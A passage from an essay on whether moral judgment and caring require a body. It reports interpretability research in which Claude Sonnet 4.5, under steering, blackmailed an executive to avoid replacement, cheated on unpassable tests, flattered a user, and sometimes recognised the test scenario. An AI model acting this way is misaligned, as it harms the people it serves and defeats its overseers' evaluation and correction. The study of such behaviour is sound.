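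Alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings, is a different kind of case because the body still responds and its signals still reach the brain. Patil and Silani linked the trait to a greater willingness to accept sacrifices, which they attributed to weaker concern for the victim (*Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*). Autistic people also tend to accept such sacrifices more often, and Cui and Nakano describe a follow-up study that tied this tendency to alexithymia. If Patil and Silani are right, a person can have all the usual bodily signals and still judge unusually because she is less moved by what happens to someone else. But the evidence is correlational, so the cause may be something else that accompanies alexithymia.

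### Body ownership and cheating

Salvatore Aglioti, who worked on both reviews of spinal injury, has also studied whether people cheat more when their body feels less like their own. A person who feels detached from the hand she uses to lie might find it easier to think of herself as honest. But detachment could also plausibly reduce cheating, because awareness of the body might make bodily desires more pressing. In studies where people listened to their own heartbeat while dividing money, they became more selfish.

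In *Reduced ownership over a virtual body modulates dishonesty* (Scattolin, Panasiti and colleagues, 2022), 50 young adults played a card game in virtual reality. They wore motion sensors so that a virtual body copied their movements. Another player had supposedly picked a card without seeing it, and the participant told that player who had won by raising either a banknote or a blank sheet of paper. The participant could lie to win money at the other player's expense.

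Participants saw the virtual body from a first-person perspective, from the same perspective but with its hands detached, or from the side. Only the side view made the body feel less like their own, although they felt equally in control of it in all three conditions. With the side view, they told more selfish lies for high rewards than for low ones. In the other two conditions, the size of the reward had no detectable effect on selfish lying.

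This result doesn't clearly support the detachment idea, because the amount of lying didn't differ significantly between the three conditions. Finding an effect of reward in one condition and failing to find it in another doesn't show that the conditions differ. Scattolin and colleagues also advise caution about the effect of ownership on moral choices.

Questionnaire results were also mixed. In *Morality in the flesh*, Scattolin, Panasiti and Aglioti (2022) ran two online studies, of 658 and 651 people. They expected people with a stronger sense of owning their bodies to attach less importance to being moral, but found the reverse both times. The connection was weak, with a correlation of 0.15 in the first study, which accounts for about 2% of the differences between people. The questionnaire also measured something closer to attention to the body than ownership of it, since it asked about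 things like sensitivity to internal tension. A second questionnaire, also meant to measure ownership, didn't relate to the first as expected, so the researchers couldn't combine them.

The participants also had a chance to cheat. They had 45 seconds to look for differences between two pictures, and were told there were ten when there were only five. Anyone who reported more than five was lying or mistaken. When higher numbers earned extra money, about 17% of people in the first study and 16% in the second reported more than five. In the first study, people who paid more attention to their bodies lied more for money if they were also not very sensitive to rewards, but the second study didn't find this.

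A third approach was to study people whose sense of body ownership is always unusual. People with body integrity dysphoria may feel that a leg isn't theirs and want a surgeon to remove it, although they can feel and move it normally. Scattolin, Panasiti and colleagues (2023), in *Ownership of the affected leg is further reduced following deceptive behaviors*, had them play a version of the card game with a pedal under each foot. They didn't lie more with the leg that felt foreign, but those who told more lies for their own gain felt even less afterwards that the leg was theirs. If this order reflects cause and effect, dishonesty changed how they felt about the leg rather than the reverse.

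For its latest study, *Embodied morality in a disembodied world* (2026), the laboratory moved to a phone app. People played 60 online dice matches against Facebook friends or strangers and could misreport their rolls. Their sense of body ownership had no significant effect on cheating. People who felt more in control of their actions were more honest, but only if they also felt that they had little power over others.

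These experiments give little reason to expect an agent to become dishonest because it lacks a body that feels like its own. They also test something different from the patient studies, because a person who watches her virtual body from the side still has a heartbeat and an empty or full stomach, and she has learned over her lifetime that people resent being cheated.

### What the patients had already learned

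Nearly all the people in these studies learned right from wrong with a working body. Pure autonomic failure usually begins in middle age, and the people in the reviews were injured after they had already learned a great deal. Body integrity dysphoria often starts in childhood, but people with it have normal sensation. These studies can therefore show whether adults need bodily feedback to use their moral abilities, but not whether children need it to acquire them.

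*The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* describes two people who injured the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in early childhood. When researchers examined them at 20 and 23, both lacked empathy and behaved amorally. Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014), in *Arrested development*, found that people with early damage to this region were more likely to approve of breaking moral rules for their own benefit. People who suffered the damage as adults rejected such acts, as healthy people do. Apparently the region helps a child learn to take other people's interests into account, but an adult who loses it can keep much of what she learned.

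The somatic marker hypothesis can explain this. A child who hits her brother sees him cry, feels dreadful and comes to associate hitting with that feeling. On this account, early brain damage would stop her from learning that association. But these children had working bodies, so their difficulties don't show that the feeling had to come from the body. Perhaps the damage stopped them from learning from good and bad outcomes of any kind.

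To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to study people with healthy brains who had lacked most bodily feedback since birth. If such people grew up with ordinary moral judgment, that would be strong evidence against the claim that moral development depends on this feedback. If their moral judgment was unusual, researchers would still have to rule out other effects of growing up with such a severe condition.

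A purely digital system resembles none of these patients. Someone with pure autonomic failure may be using shortcuts that her brain built up over decades of blushing, sweating and feeling sick with guilt. A text-only assistant has never had those reactions and has learned instead from what people wrote about theirs. The patients' success at moral judgment suggests that the assistant may not need bodily reactions when it makes a decision, but it can't show whether written accounts are an adequate substitute for having had those reactions in the past.

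## Whether caring requires a body that can be hurt

A nurse can work out that it's wrong to force a pill on a patient, and not do it, without caring much what happens to her. A nurse who cares will go back later to see whether the patient has eaten, and will mind if she hasn't. Some neuroscientists and roboticists suspect that a machine can't care in this way unless it has a body that can be hurt.

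Their argument is roughly as follows. The nurse can fall ill, go hungry and die, so some outcomes are bad for her whatever anyone thinks of them, and that is why harm means something to her. The text-only assistant has nothing comparable to lose. Giving a bad answer doesn't injure it, and if its computer fails mid-conversation, another copy can carry on. An agent with nothing to lose has no reason of its own to prefer one outcome to another, so it can't care about harm, even if it follows rules about it.

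This argument depends heavily on what it means to have something at stake. In a loose sense, an agent has a stake in any outcome that matters to it. Caring certainly requires a stake in this sense, but only because the two are nearly the same thing, and it isn't clear why either would require a body. In a strict sense, an agent has a stake only in outcomes that can harm or benefit the agent itself. A body is an obvious source of such stakes, but it is doubtful that caring requires them. A dying man who sets money aside for his granddaughter's schooling, for example, cares about events he won't live to see. The argument is persuasive partly because it is easy to switch between the two senses without noticing.

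### Two papers from Genoa

In *Bio-inspired cognitive robotics vs. embodied AI for socially acceptable, civilized robots*, Morasso (2026) proposes as a working hypothesis that full cognitive embodiment is the "conditio sine qua non", or indispensable condition, that explains the human propensity to ethics. In his view, full embodiment requires a mind to develop through its own bodily interactions with the world and with other people, so putting a large AI model into a robot would not be enough.

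Morasso argues that human thinking develops through the body, drawing on Jean Piaget's stages of child development, James Gibson's account of how animals perceive what they can do with things, and Lev Vygotsky's work on social learning. He mostly asserts the connection to ethics. He writes that life experience, including an awareness of one's limits and of death, shapes human intelligence, and that this is the fundamental reason people are sensitive to ethics. But he doesn't explain why knowing that one will die should make a person kinder rather than greedier.

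Morasso's conclusion about machines needs further argument, because a different kind of learner might not need the development that people do. He rules this out by describing current AI models as disembodied and ethically agnostic "by definition and by design", which assumes what he needs to show. He also objects that nobody can guarantee the reliability of values that developers add through training data or a separate value system. He illustrates the danger with Isaac Asimov's stories about robots whose built-in laws conflict. The stories are a fair warning about rigid rules, but parents can't guarantee the reliability of their children's values either.

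An earlier paper from the same institute makes a more modest claim and supports it better. In *Mutual human-robot understanding for a robot-enhanced society*, Sandini, Sciutti and Morasso (2025) say that ethics is outside their focus. They want engineers to build "baby" robots that start with minimal abilities and learn by acting. Like Pezzulo and colleagues, they think an agent learns cause and effect by acting, and they cite research in which four-year-olds worked out causes by experimenting. They also describe robot arms that had learned from many demonstrations but could do much worse when the tablecloth's pattern changed.

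Sandini and colleagues expect learning by acting to help robots learn norms as well. If a robot and its teacher have learned in similar ways, the teacher can understand the robot's mistakes and correct them. She might then teach it whether to do something as well as how, much as parents teach children what is acceptable in their family. This is a reasonable case for letting robots learn by acting alongside people, but it doesn't depend on the robot being vulnerable, since a robot that nothing could damage might learn just as well. Sandini and colleagues also cite evidence that two-year-olds infer causes from watching other people, so even small children get some of their causal knowledge without acting themselves.

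### Machines with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientist Kingson Man and the neurologist Antonio Damasio propose a mechanism by which being vulnerable could lead a machine to care about something, which neither paper from Genoa explains. They start from the common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and ask whose goals these are. An organism has at least one goal of its own, which is to stay alive. It pursues that goal through homeostasis, the regulation of internal states such as temperature so that they remain compatible with life.

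According to Man and Damasio, feelings in creatures with minds express how well the creature is regulating itself. A machine that regulated itself in a similar way might therefore acquire an equivalent of feeling, and with it a source of motivation. *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, in Science News, describes their idea as building a robot that can sense threats to its own existence and would have to develop feelings to guide its behaviour. Man and Damasio suggest using soft materials, and cite work on electronic skin that can locate damage and on electronics that repair themselves. A care robot with such a skin could detect a cut on its arm before the arm stopped working.

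Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, whose work Man and Damasio cite, published a learning rule of this kind in 2014. The agent tracks how far its internal state is from an ideal state, and the reward for an action is how much it reduces that distance. Suppose the care robot's ideal battery level is 80% and its current level is 30%. In the simplest version, recharging to 50% earns it 20 points, but charging beyond 80% loses it points. The value of the charger depends on the robot's own condition, as the value of food does for an animal.

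A programmer could implement this rule without a physical battery by writing a program that lowers a number over time and shuts down when the number reaches zero. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) describes an artificial agent with this kind of engineered precariousness, whose requests and refusals help determine whether it can continue. The paper distinguishes this precariousness from the stronger physical case, in which the environment can wear down an agent's sensors, motors and computing hardware in open-ended ways.

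A loss is presumably serious because nobody can undo it, and that doesn't depend on whether the agent has a body. If a care robot's makers back up its software and memories every night, it loses only a day's memories and some hardware when it falls down the stairs. A program could lose everything if only one copy existed and nobody was allowed to back it up. So even if caring requires having something to lose, an agent might need to be irreplaceable rather than embodied.

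### From self-preservation to concern for others

A robot that protected its battery and skin would still have no evident reason to care about anyone else. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) try to connect self-preservation with care for others in machines for work such as eldercare and disaster response. They point out that organisms manage to survive and look after one another despite being vulnerable and mortal, which designers usually treat as problems to avoid. They argue that machines that never face the conditions of physical life may not understand how or why to care for themselves or anyone else. They suggest that mortal machines that regulate themselves and keep learning may be more trustworthy.

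One way to make the connection is artificial empathy, in which another person's distress changes the machine's internal state. Suppose the care robot's measure of its own condition got worse whenever the woman seemed to be in pain. Helping her would improve that measure, but so would leaving the room, switching off its microphone or talking her out of complaining. People sometimes behave this way too, as when someone stops visiting a sick friend because the visits are too upsetting. The designers would have to make the robot respond to how the woman is, not only to the signals of distress that reach it. If they managed that, it is unclear what putting the robot at risk would add.

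In *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Joe Cruz, a philosopher at Williams College, links bodies to morality without relying on pain or death. He argues that any AI with the full, flexible intelligence of a human will have to be embodied, and will then face the conditions that gave rise to human morality. Its plans will conflict with other agents' plans because resources are finite. It will achieve more by cooperating than by working alone, and it will depend on tools, knowledge and customs that it shares with others. So it will have to deal with questions of fairness, reciprocity and retribution. Cruz therefore expects AIs' values to vary no more than human values do.

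Cruz replies to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that a very intelligent agent could have almost any goal, including counting grains of sand. Cruz accepts that this is possible in principle but thinks that living in the world restricts which goals a real agent will have.

The conditions Cruz describes are real, but they only give agents a problem to solve. He lists conflict and deception among the ways to settle a clash over resources, and neither is moral. A con artist depends on other people, studies them closely and knows their customs well. Cruz adds that an AI with values too far from ours wouldn't seem intelligent to us, but it could still do a great deal of damage. The conditions also don't require a physical body. Software agents can run short of computing time and benefit from cooperating, and Cruz accepts that it is enough for his argument if agents perceive and think as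 if they had bodies.

Cruz also points out that AIs need not start life helpless, so they may never need parents. This difference from people may matter more, because Haidt and other psychologists trace human compassion to the evolution of parental care. If Haidt's account is right, people came to care about suffering largely because their children could suffer, and their own vulnerability may have had less to do with it.

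### Testing the vulnerability argument

A vulnerable body doesn't guarantee concern for others. Torturers can be hurt too, and their own experience of pain helps them choose what to do to their victims. Neither Morasso nor Cruz would deny this, since Morasso thinks the human propensity to ethics needs careful education before it becomes wisdom, and Cruz acknowledges that people routinely do immoral things. The serious disagreement is about whether vulnerability is necessary for concern.

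Making a machine vulnerable might make it worse to have around. A care robot with 5% of its battery left would have a reason to go to its charger while a woman in its care was calling for help. If it treated its own survival as a goal, it would also have a reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off, even someone with a good reason. Its designers could rank the woman's needs above its survival, but then her needs would have to matter to the robot for some reason other than its survival, and that is the concern for others that its vulnerability was supposed to explain.

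The claim that caring requires vulnerability is difficult to test, because every creature known to care about others is vulnerable. Suppose a drug made the nurse immune to injury, illness and death. She would have less to fear from an infectious patient and might be more willing to sit with him, and it is hard to see why she would stop caring about him. As with the patients who lost bodily feedback as adults, a defender of the argument can reply that she learned to care while she could still be hurt.

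The idea of someone who cares but has never been vulnerable doesn't seem contradictory. Many theologians have held that God loves people and that nothing can harm God. Whether or not they are right, people have understood this claim for centuries, which would be strange if caring simply meant having something to lose.

Perhaps caring is better understood as a disposition to act in certain ways. Someone who cares about another person keeps track of how they are doing without being asked, tries another approach when the first fails, and gives up other things for their sake. Something in the agent has to give the other person's welfare this weight. In people, emotions largely do this, and researchers have found states in a language model that serve some of the same functions.

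### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for functional emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

As a language model processes text, its network produces long lists of numbers called activations. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the pattern in these numbers that goes with each emotion. They chose 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, 12 on each of 100 topics. The stories couldn't use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so they had to convey the emotion indirectly, for instance through dialogue, body language or physical sensations. The model's descriptions of bodies drew on what it had learned from text.

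The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations for each emotion. They subtracted the average across all the emotions from each of these averages, which left what was distinctive about, say, desperation. They also removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral text. They call each result an emotion vector.

The vectors responded to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user reported taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol. As the researchers raised the stated dose towards a lethal level without changing the rest of the message, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

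To test whether the vectors were related to the model's preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. They converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Activities tended to score higher the more they activated the "blissful" vector (r = 0.71) and lower the more they activated the "hostile" vector (r = −0.74).

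These correlations could have arisen without the vectors having any influence, so the researchers tested this by steering, or adding a vector to the model's activations. Adding "blissful" as the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average. Under the usual chess formula, that would raise its chance of winning an even contest from 50% to about 77%. Adding "hostile" lowered scores by 303 points. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering closely matched the original correlation (r = 0.85). But the scores came from the model's answers about what it would prefer, and it didn't have to do any of the activities.

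### Desperation, nervousness and love

Steering also affected the model's behaviour. In one test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails reveal that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair, which the model could use for blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone. Anthropic says in its summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), that the released model rarely resorts to blackmail.

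| Steering | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |

The researchers changed the activations by only about 5% of their typical size. Desperation also made cheating more common in seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers strongly suppressed the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when they strongly increased it. In some of these runs, its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical and showed no sign of desperation.

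The blackmail results pose a problem for the vulnerability argument. In one run with added desperation, the model concluded that threatening the executive was its "only chance to survive". Although it had no body and was only playing a role, it reasoned as if it had a lot to lose and behaved worse.

A different vector, "nervous", seemed to restrain the model. When the researchers reduced it, the model blackmailed more often and expressed few moral reservations. Without steering, the model usually showed some concern about the ethics of blackmail even when it went ahead. Perhaps something that functions like unease was holding it back.

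Warmth was less reliable. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model a message from someone who believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Normally the model politely suggested that these were coincidences and proposed a way to check. When the researchers increased "loving", it praised the person's extraordinary intuition and called the paintings a gift. When they reduced "loving", it rejected the belief more bluntly. An assistant with more of this warmth might tell the woman that she knows her own body best without asking why she was refusing the pill, which someone who cared about her would also want to know.

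### What the vectors leave out

Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything. They also found no emotional state that persisted through a conversation. The vectors mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The model used the same vectors for the assistant, the user and characters in stories, so they weren't specific to the assistant.

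The researchers also looked for a more lasting emotional state. They trained a detector on dialogues in which a speaker's emotion might be hidden or irrelevant to the topic. For hidden emotions, it identified the right one of 15 about 76% of the time, compared with 7% by chance. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most strongly had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A lasting state might still exist in a form that their methods missed. The model can also recompute the relevant emotion from earlier parts of a conversation.

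The lack of a persistent state matters less for caring than it may seem to. A sleeping mother still cares about her children, even though she isn't feeling anything about them, because her caring lies partly in how she would respond if one of them cried. A language model could likewise have a stable tendency to respond to people's distress without any state that lasts between responses. The evidence on flattery is a bigger problem, because it suggests that what looks like love in the model can occur without concern for someone's good.

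Steering is also artificial, and a large enough push might make a model do things that its ordinary states never would. There is some evidence against this, because even without steering, the "desperate" vector was more active in the versions of the blackmail prompt, out of six, that produced more blackmail. But all of this comes from one model, and others may work differently.

### Harmless taboos

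Moral dumbfounding occurs when people keep condemning an act even though they can't point to any harm in it. Researchers study it with harmless taboo violations, such as a family eating its pet dog after a car killed the dog. Many psychologists take dumbfounding as a sign that the verdict comes from a feeling, because the person's reasons don't support it.

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* reports how three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1-Preview and GPT-5, responded to such cases. The models judged the acts much as people do, but slightly more leniently, and were less inclined than people to stop them. How wrong they called an act depended on how much they said it bothered them rather than how harmful they said it was. Researchers associate this pattern with intuitive, emotional judgment in people.

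The models may have learned this pattern from what people write about taboos, without being bothered at all. A model's statement that an act bothers it could come from the same source as its verdict, so steering would be a better test. If increasing a model's "disgusted" vector made its verdict on the dead-dog meal harsher, and reducing the vector made the verdict milder, the verdict would depend on something that works like disgust.

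In a second experiment, GPT-5 acted as an agent and was asked directly to help with the taboo acts. It consistently condemned them but often helped anyway. It always refused when a request in a control scenario stated a malicious purpose. The study treats the gap between judgment and action as a central limitation of language models. That may be too harsh, because the acts were chosen for being harmless. Someone can find a neighbour's dinner revolting and still lend him a pan, because what he eats is his own business. It would be more worrying if GPT-5 condemned harmful acts and then helped with them, and its refusals in the control scenario are some evidence that it doesn't.

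### Sentimentalism

Sentimentalism is the view that moral judgment rests on feeling. Its best-known defender is the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Lazar asks whether a morally competent AI that felt nothing would be a counterexample to sentimentalism, and whether functional emotions in such an AI would support the view. The answers depend on what it means for moral judgment to "rest on" feeling.

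Some sentimentalists make the psychological claim that feelings cause people's moral judgments. No machine could refute this, since it is about people, but the dumbfounding study weakens one piece of evidence for it. If a model without feelings can produce the typical human pattern of answers, the pattern alone doesn't prove that feelings produce it in people. Defenders need other evidence, such as the ginger experiments, in which researchers changed the feeling itself.

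A bolder sentimentalist holds that judging an act wrong partly consists in feeling disapproval of it. On this view, a language model that feels nothing makes no moral judgments, however good its answers are. It is more like an anthropologist who can tell you which foods a community forbids but would happily eat them herself. GPT-5 was willing to help with acts it had just condemned, which fits this comparison quite well. The comparison fits less well when a model refuses to help a swindler and explains what is wrong with a scheme that nobody has described before. The sentimentalist then has to say what such a model lacks besides the feeling.

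One possible answer is that functional emotions are close enough to feelings. The results on nervousness and desperation fit the sentimentalist idea that getting from a judgment to an action requires something like emotion. But Claude learned from the writing of people who have emotions, so it would probably have picked up emotional patterns whether or not morality requires them. The evidence would be stronger if a system trained without such writing became morally competent and developed similar states. Sentimentalists who accept functional emotions as enough would also have to accept that moral judgment requires neither a body nor anything felt.

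Other sentimentalists hold that feelings set the standard of right and wrong, so that an act is wrong if informed and impartial people would disapprove of it. Similarly, what makes something red is arguably how it looks to people with normal sight, but a colour-blind person with the right instrument can still sort red things from green ones. An AI that felt nothing could likewise learn to identify wrongs reliably, but it would be relying on a standard that came from people's feelings.

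## Adjusting to a situation in real time

Late in the evening, the woman gets out of bed to go to the bathroom. She waves the nurse away but begins to sway after two steps. Someone reading about this could think for an hour about whether a nurse may take hold of a patient who has just refused help, but the nurse has about a second to decide. She can't yet tell whether the woman is falling or only finding her balance, and whatever the nurse does will change what the woman does next. A hand on the elbow may steady her, or it may make her pull away and lose her footing.

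An agent that notices the right things, reasons well and cares what happens can still act too late. A written case can't reveal this failure, because the situation it describes doesn't change while the reader thinks.

### Ready dispositions and the stopping rule

Colin Allen, who wrote *Moral Machines* with Wallach, thinks that limited time and information make "embodied dispositions" an essential part of moral agency. In the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, he reasons that nobody has time to compute all the consequences of an action, even with perfect information, so moral agents must already be disposed to react acceptably. They can adjust the disposition later, through reflection. If a nurse grabs a patient too hard and leaves a bruise, her regret may make her gentler next time, and so may a reasoned decision to live up to some principle. The roboticist Benjamin Kuipers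 has made a similar point about urgent decisions.

The argument works just as well if the dispositions aren't embodied. A disposition is a lasting readiness to respond in a certain way, and a trained neural network has many of them without having a body, though they may be bad ones. The network produces each word with a fixed amount of computation and doesn't have to work through the consequences.

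Computer scientists who study reasoning about reasoning, such as Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, have a general rule that an agent should keep deliberating before it acts as long as the expected gain from more thought exceeds the loss from delay.

Some invented numbers show how this stopping rule applies to the fall. Suppose a fall does 100 units of harm. Grabbing the woman's arm does 10, whether or not she is falling, because it hurts and overrides her wishes. If the nurse grabs at once, she has a 90% chance of preventing a real fall. If the nurse watches for another fifth of a second, she will know whether the woman is falling, but her chance of preventing a fall drops to 70%.

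| What the nurse does | Expected harm if a fall is 60% likely | Expected harm if a fall is 10% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Grabs at once | 16 | 11 |
| Watches, then grabs only if the woman is falling | 24 | 4 |
| Does nothing | 60 | 10 |

When a fall is 60% likely, watching spares the woman an unnecessary grab 40% of the time, which prevents an average of 0.4 × 10 = 4 units of harm. But the delay adds an average of 0.6 × 0.2 × 100 = 12 units, so the nurse should grab her. When a fall is 10% likely, watching prevents 9 units and the delay adds 2, so the nurse should keep watching. The harm prevented equals the harm added when the chance of a fall is one in three. With the refused pill, a ten-minute delay usually does almost no harm, and the nurse has plenty of time to ask why.

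Applying the stopping rule also takes time, and nobody can do the arithmetic while a patient sways. The nurse needs a habit, formed through training and experience, that roughly matches the rule's answer. So in emergencies the rule supports Allen's view. The nurse should do almost no deliberating on the spot, and most of the thinking has to happen earlier, as she forms the habit.

Scheutz argues in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* that designers can compute strategies in advance for a narrow domain, but a robot in the open world will meet situations that nobody prepared it for. He also points out that gathering information can itself be morally risky. In one of his examples, a patient in severe pain asks a care robot for medication. The robot has to consult a remote supervisor first, but the connection is down. The medicine would be harmless, and each further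 attempt to call prolongs the patient's pain. The stopping rule implies that the robot should eventually give up calling. It doesn't settle whether the robot may then hand over the medicine, because the duty to ask may serve purposes other than getting information.

### A robot that kept others out of a hole

Roboticists have tested this kind of decision in a very simple environment. For *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a small wheeled robot that drove across an arena towards a goal, past a 60-centimetre square that counted as a hole. Other robots, which stood in for people, couldn't detect the hole and drove straight at it. They swerved to avoid collisions, so the first robot could save one by getting in its way.

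Every half second, a program simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 movements the robot could make, including what the stand-in would probably do. It then scored the danger to both. In the basic version, safety scored 0, a slow collision 4 and a fall into the hole 10. If the stand-in would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot carried on to its goal while avoiding the hole. Otherwise it chose the movement that was least dangerous for the stand-in, even at some risk to itself.

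With one stand-in, the robot prevented the fall every time. The researchers then added a second, heading for the hole from the same distance. In a blog post, Winfield (2014) reports that in 33 runs the robot saved one stand-in 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. It had enough time to save one in those 14 runs, but Winfield found from the videos that it had started towards one stand-in, turned towards the other and run out of time.

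The robot chose afresh every half second and gave no extra weight to a rescue it had already begun, so when the two dangers were nearly equal, a tiny change in position could reverse its choice. A faster computer might not have solved this. The successful runs depended on luck, because small differences in starting time meant that the program sometimes detected one danger before the other. Winfield's team had deliberately left out any rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists should decide on one. But a coin toss would probably have led to more rescues, as long as the robot stuck to the result, because reconsidering a choice between two equally good rescues gains nothing and every change of direction wastes time.

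Later versions compared fewer options and switched between them less readily. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) used humanoid robots and compared at most five destinations, citing evidence that people weigh only two or three strategies at a time. Their program enforced the best option only if it scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best, with safety scored from 0 to 1. This prevented switches over small differences.

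The program may not cure the dithering. The tests put only one stand-in in danger, and two equally urgent rescues would get similar scores, so neither would lead by 0.2 and the robot might not begin either. The stand-in also walked at only about three centimetres a second, so one decision per second was quick enough. That would be too slow for a falling patient.

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, describe a robot that devised rescue plans only when its ordinary options failed an ethical check. It then considered only three places to intercept the person, and chose among them based on urgency. If the person was still far from danger, it preferred the place it could reach with the most time to spare before the person arrived, in case its prediction was wrong. If the person was close to danger, it preferred the shortest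 walk, because a walking robot may fall over.

Researchers can also prove that a simplified version of such a robot decides correctly. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) proves that if the robot believes someone is in danger and has a safe path to them, that person will stay out of the hole. But this robot moves on a grid of 25 squares and can reach any square in one step, so the proof covers the logic of the decision and leaves out most of the difficulty of acting in time.

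### Meaning that two people make together

Winfield's robot predicted where the others would go, but they made no predictions about it. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021) describes a test in which two robots approached head-on, each simulating the other. Four times out of five, they passed each other as pedestrians do, both moving to their own left or both to their own right.

Two people trying to pass each other in a corridor sometimes both step the same way, then both step back, and each attempt to get out of the way blocks the other again. The philosopher Hanne De Jaegher and the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo used this example in 2007 to introduce participatory sense-making. They argue that people often create meaning together, through timing, gaze and posture, rather than each working out privately what the other means and then responding. The interaction can also take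 a course that neither person chose.

Suppose the nurse at the bedside holds out the glass of water. The woman stiffens, the nurse draws the glass back a little, and after a moment the woman reaches for it. If the nurse had kept the glass where it was, the same gesture would have put pressure on the woman. Nobody could have said in the first half second whether the gesture was an offer or a demand, because that depended partly on what the two of them did next. If this is right, even a nurse who had correctly read the woman's mind beforehand would still have had to adjust to her response.

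An experiment by Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart (2009) provides the best evidence against a sceptic who says that the nurse and the woman are simply predicting each other very fast, as the two robots did. Two people who couldn't see or hear each other moved cursors along a shared invisible line. Each felt a touch on a finger whenever their cursor met the other person's cursor, a decoy that copied that cursor's movements at a distance, or a stationary object. They had to click when they thought they had met the other person.

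About two thirds of the clicks were on the real cursor and under a quarter were on the decoy. Yet participants were no more likely to click after any single contact with the cursor than after one with the decoy. The cursor received more clicks because both people turned back whenever they felt a touch, so they kept running into each other. When someone touched a decoy, its owner felt nothing and moved on. Some of the sorting therefore came from the interaction, and neither person could have done it alone. This shows that two people can achieve something jointly without each having worked it out, though it isn't moral understanding.

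The experiment also suggests that people don't need a rich channel for this. They had one line and one kind of touch, with no faces or voices. What mattered was that each could respond while the other was still acting.

Text conversation allows a more limited form of participatory sense-making. The assistant sees the woman's message only once it is complete, so it misses her hesitation while typing, and it can't soften a sentence halfway through because her face has changed. But the two can still work out meaning together from one message to the next. For example, she writes "fine", the assistant asks whether she means yes or wants it to stop asking, and her answer gives "fine" a meaning it may not have had when she typed it.

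Voice adds pauses, interruptions and small noises of agreement. Tanya Stivers and colleagues (2009) compared ten languages and found that people typically leave a gap of about a fifth of a second between turns, so listeners must start preparing their replies before the speaker finishes. If a voice assistant waits for silence and then takes two seconds to prepare a reply, the delay alone may make it seem reluctant or disapproving. A faster assistant could avoid this, though it still could not see the woman's posture and gaze. People talking by telephone can't see each other either, and they manage to comfort and persuade each other.

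### How people act when the choice is real

Being in a live situation can change what people choose as well as how quickly they choose. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) brought 192 students one at a time into a room with two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter explained that when a 20-second countdown on a laptop ended, the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse actually received a shock.

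Another 83 students only read about this choice and said what they would do. Of these, 34% would have let the five mice suffer, compared with 16% of the students facing real mice. This result is hard to reconcile with Greene's account of the trolley dilemmas. As Bostyn and colleagues point out, a real victim should provoke a stronger emotional response, and on Greene's account that should make people less willing to harm one to spare several.

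The students in the room had also judged ten written dilemmas a week or two earlier. Their answers didn't reliably predict whether they pressed the button, although the same dilemmas did predict what the readers said they would do. Critics objected that a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that their study was too small to test the difference. However, students who had favoured sacrifice on paper pressed the button sooner and felt less doubt and discomfort.

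Many students suspected a trick, and on average they were 55% sure that there would be no shocks. In a newer experiment, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, participants could let two people receive painful shocks or have a third person shocked instead. Their answers to written dilemmas moderately predicted what they did, so the earlier failure to find a link may have been due to chance or to the use of mice.

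Two other findings from that experiment are more relevant to the role of the body. Participants' distance from the potential victims did not significantly affect their choices. When participants faced the same choice a second time, about a third switched, mainly to share the pain more fairly. They were responding to what they had already done to particular people, which a single written dilemma leaves out.

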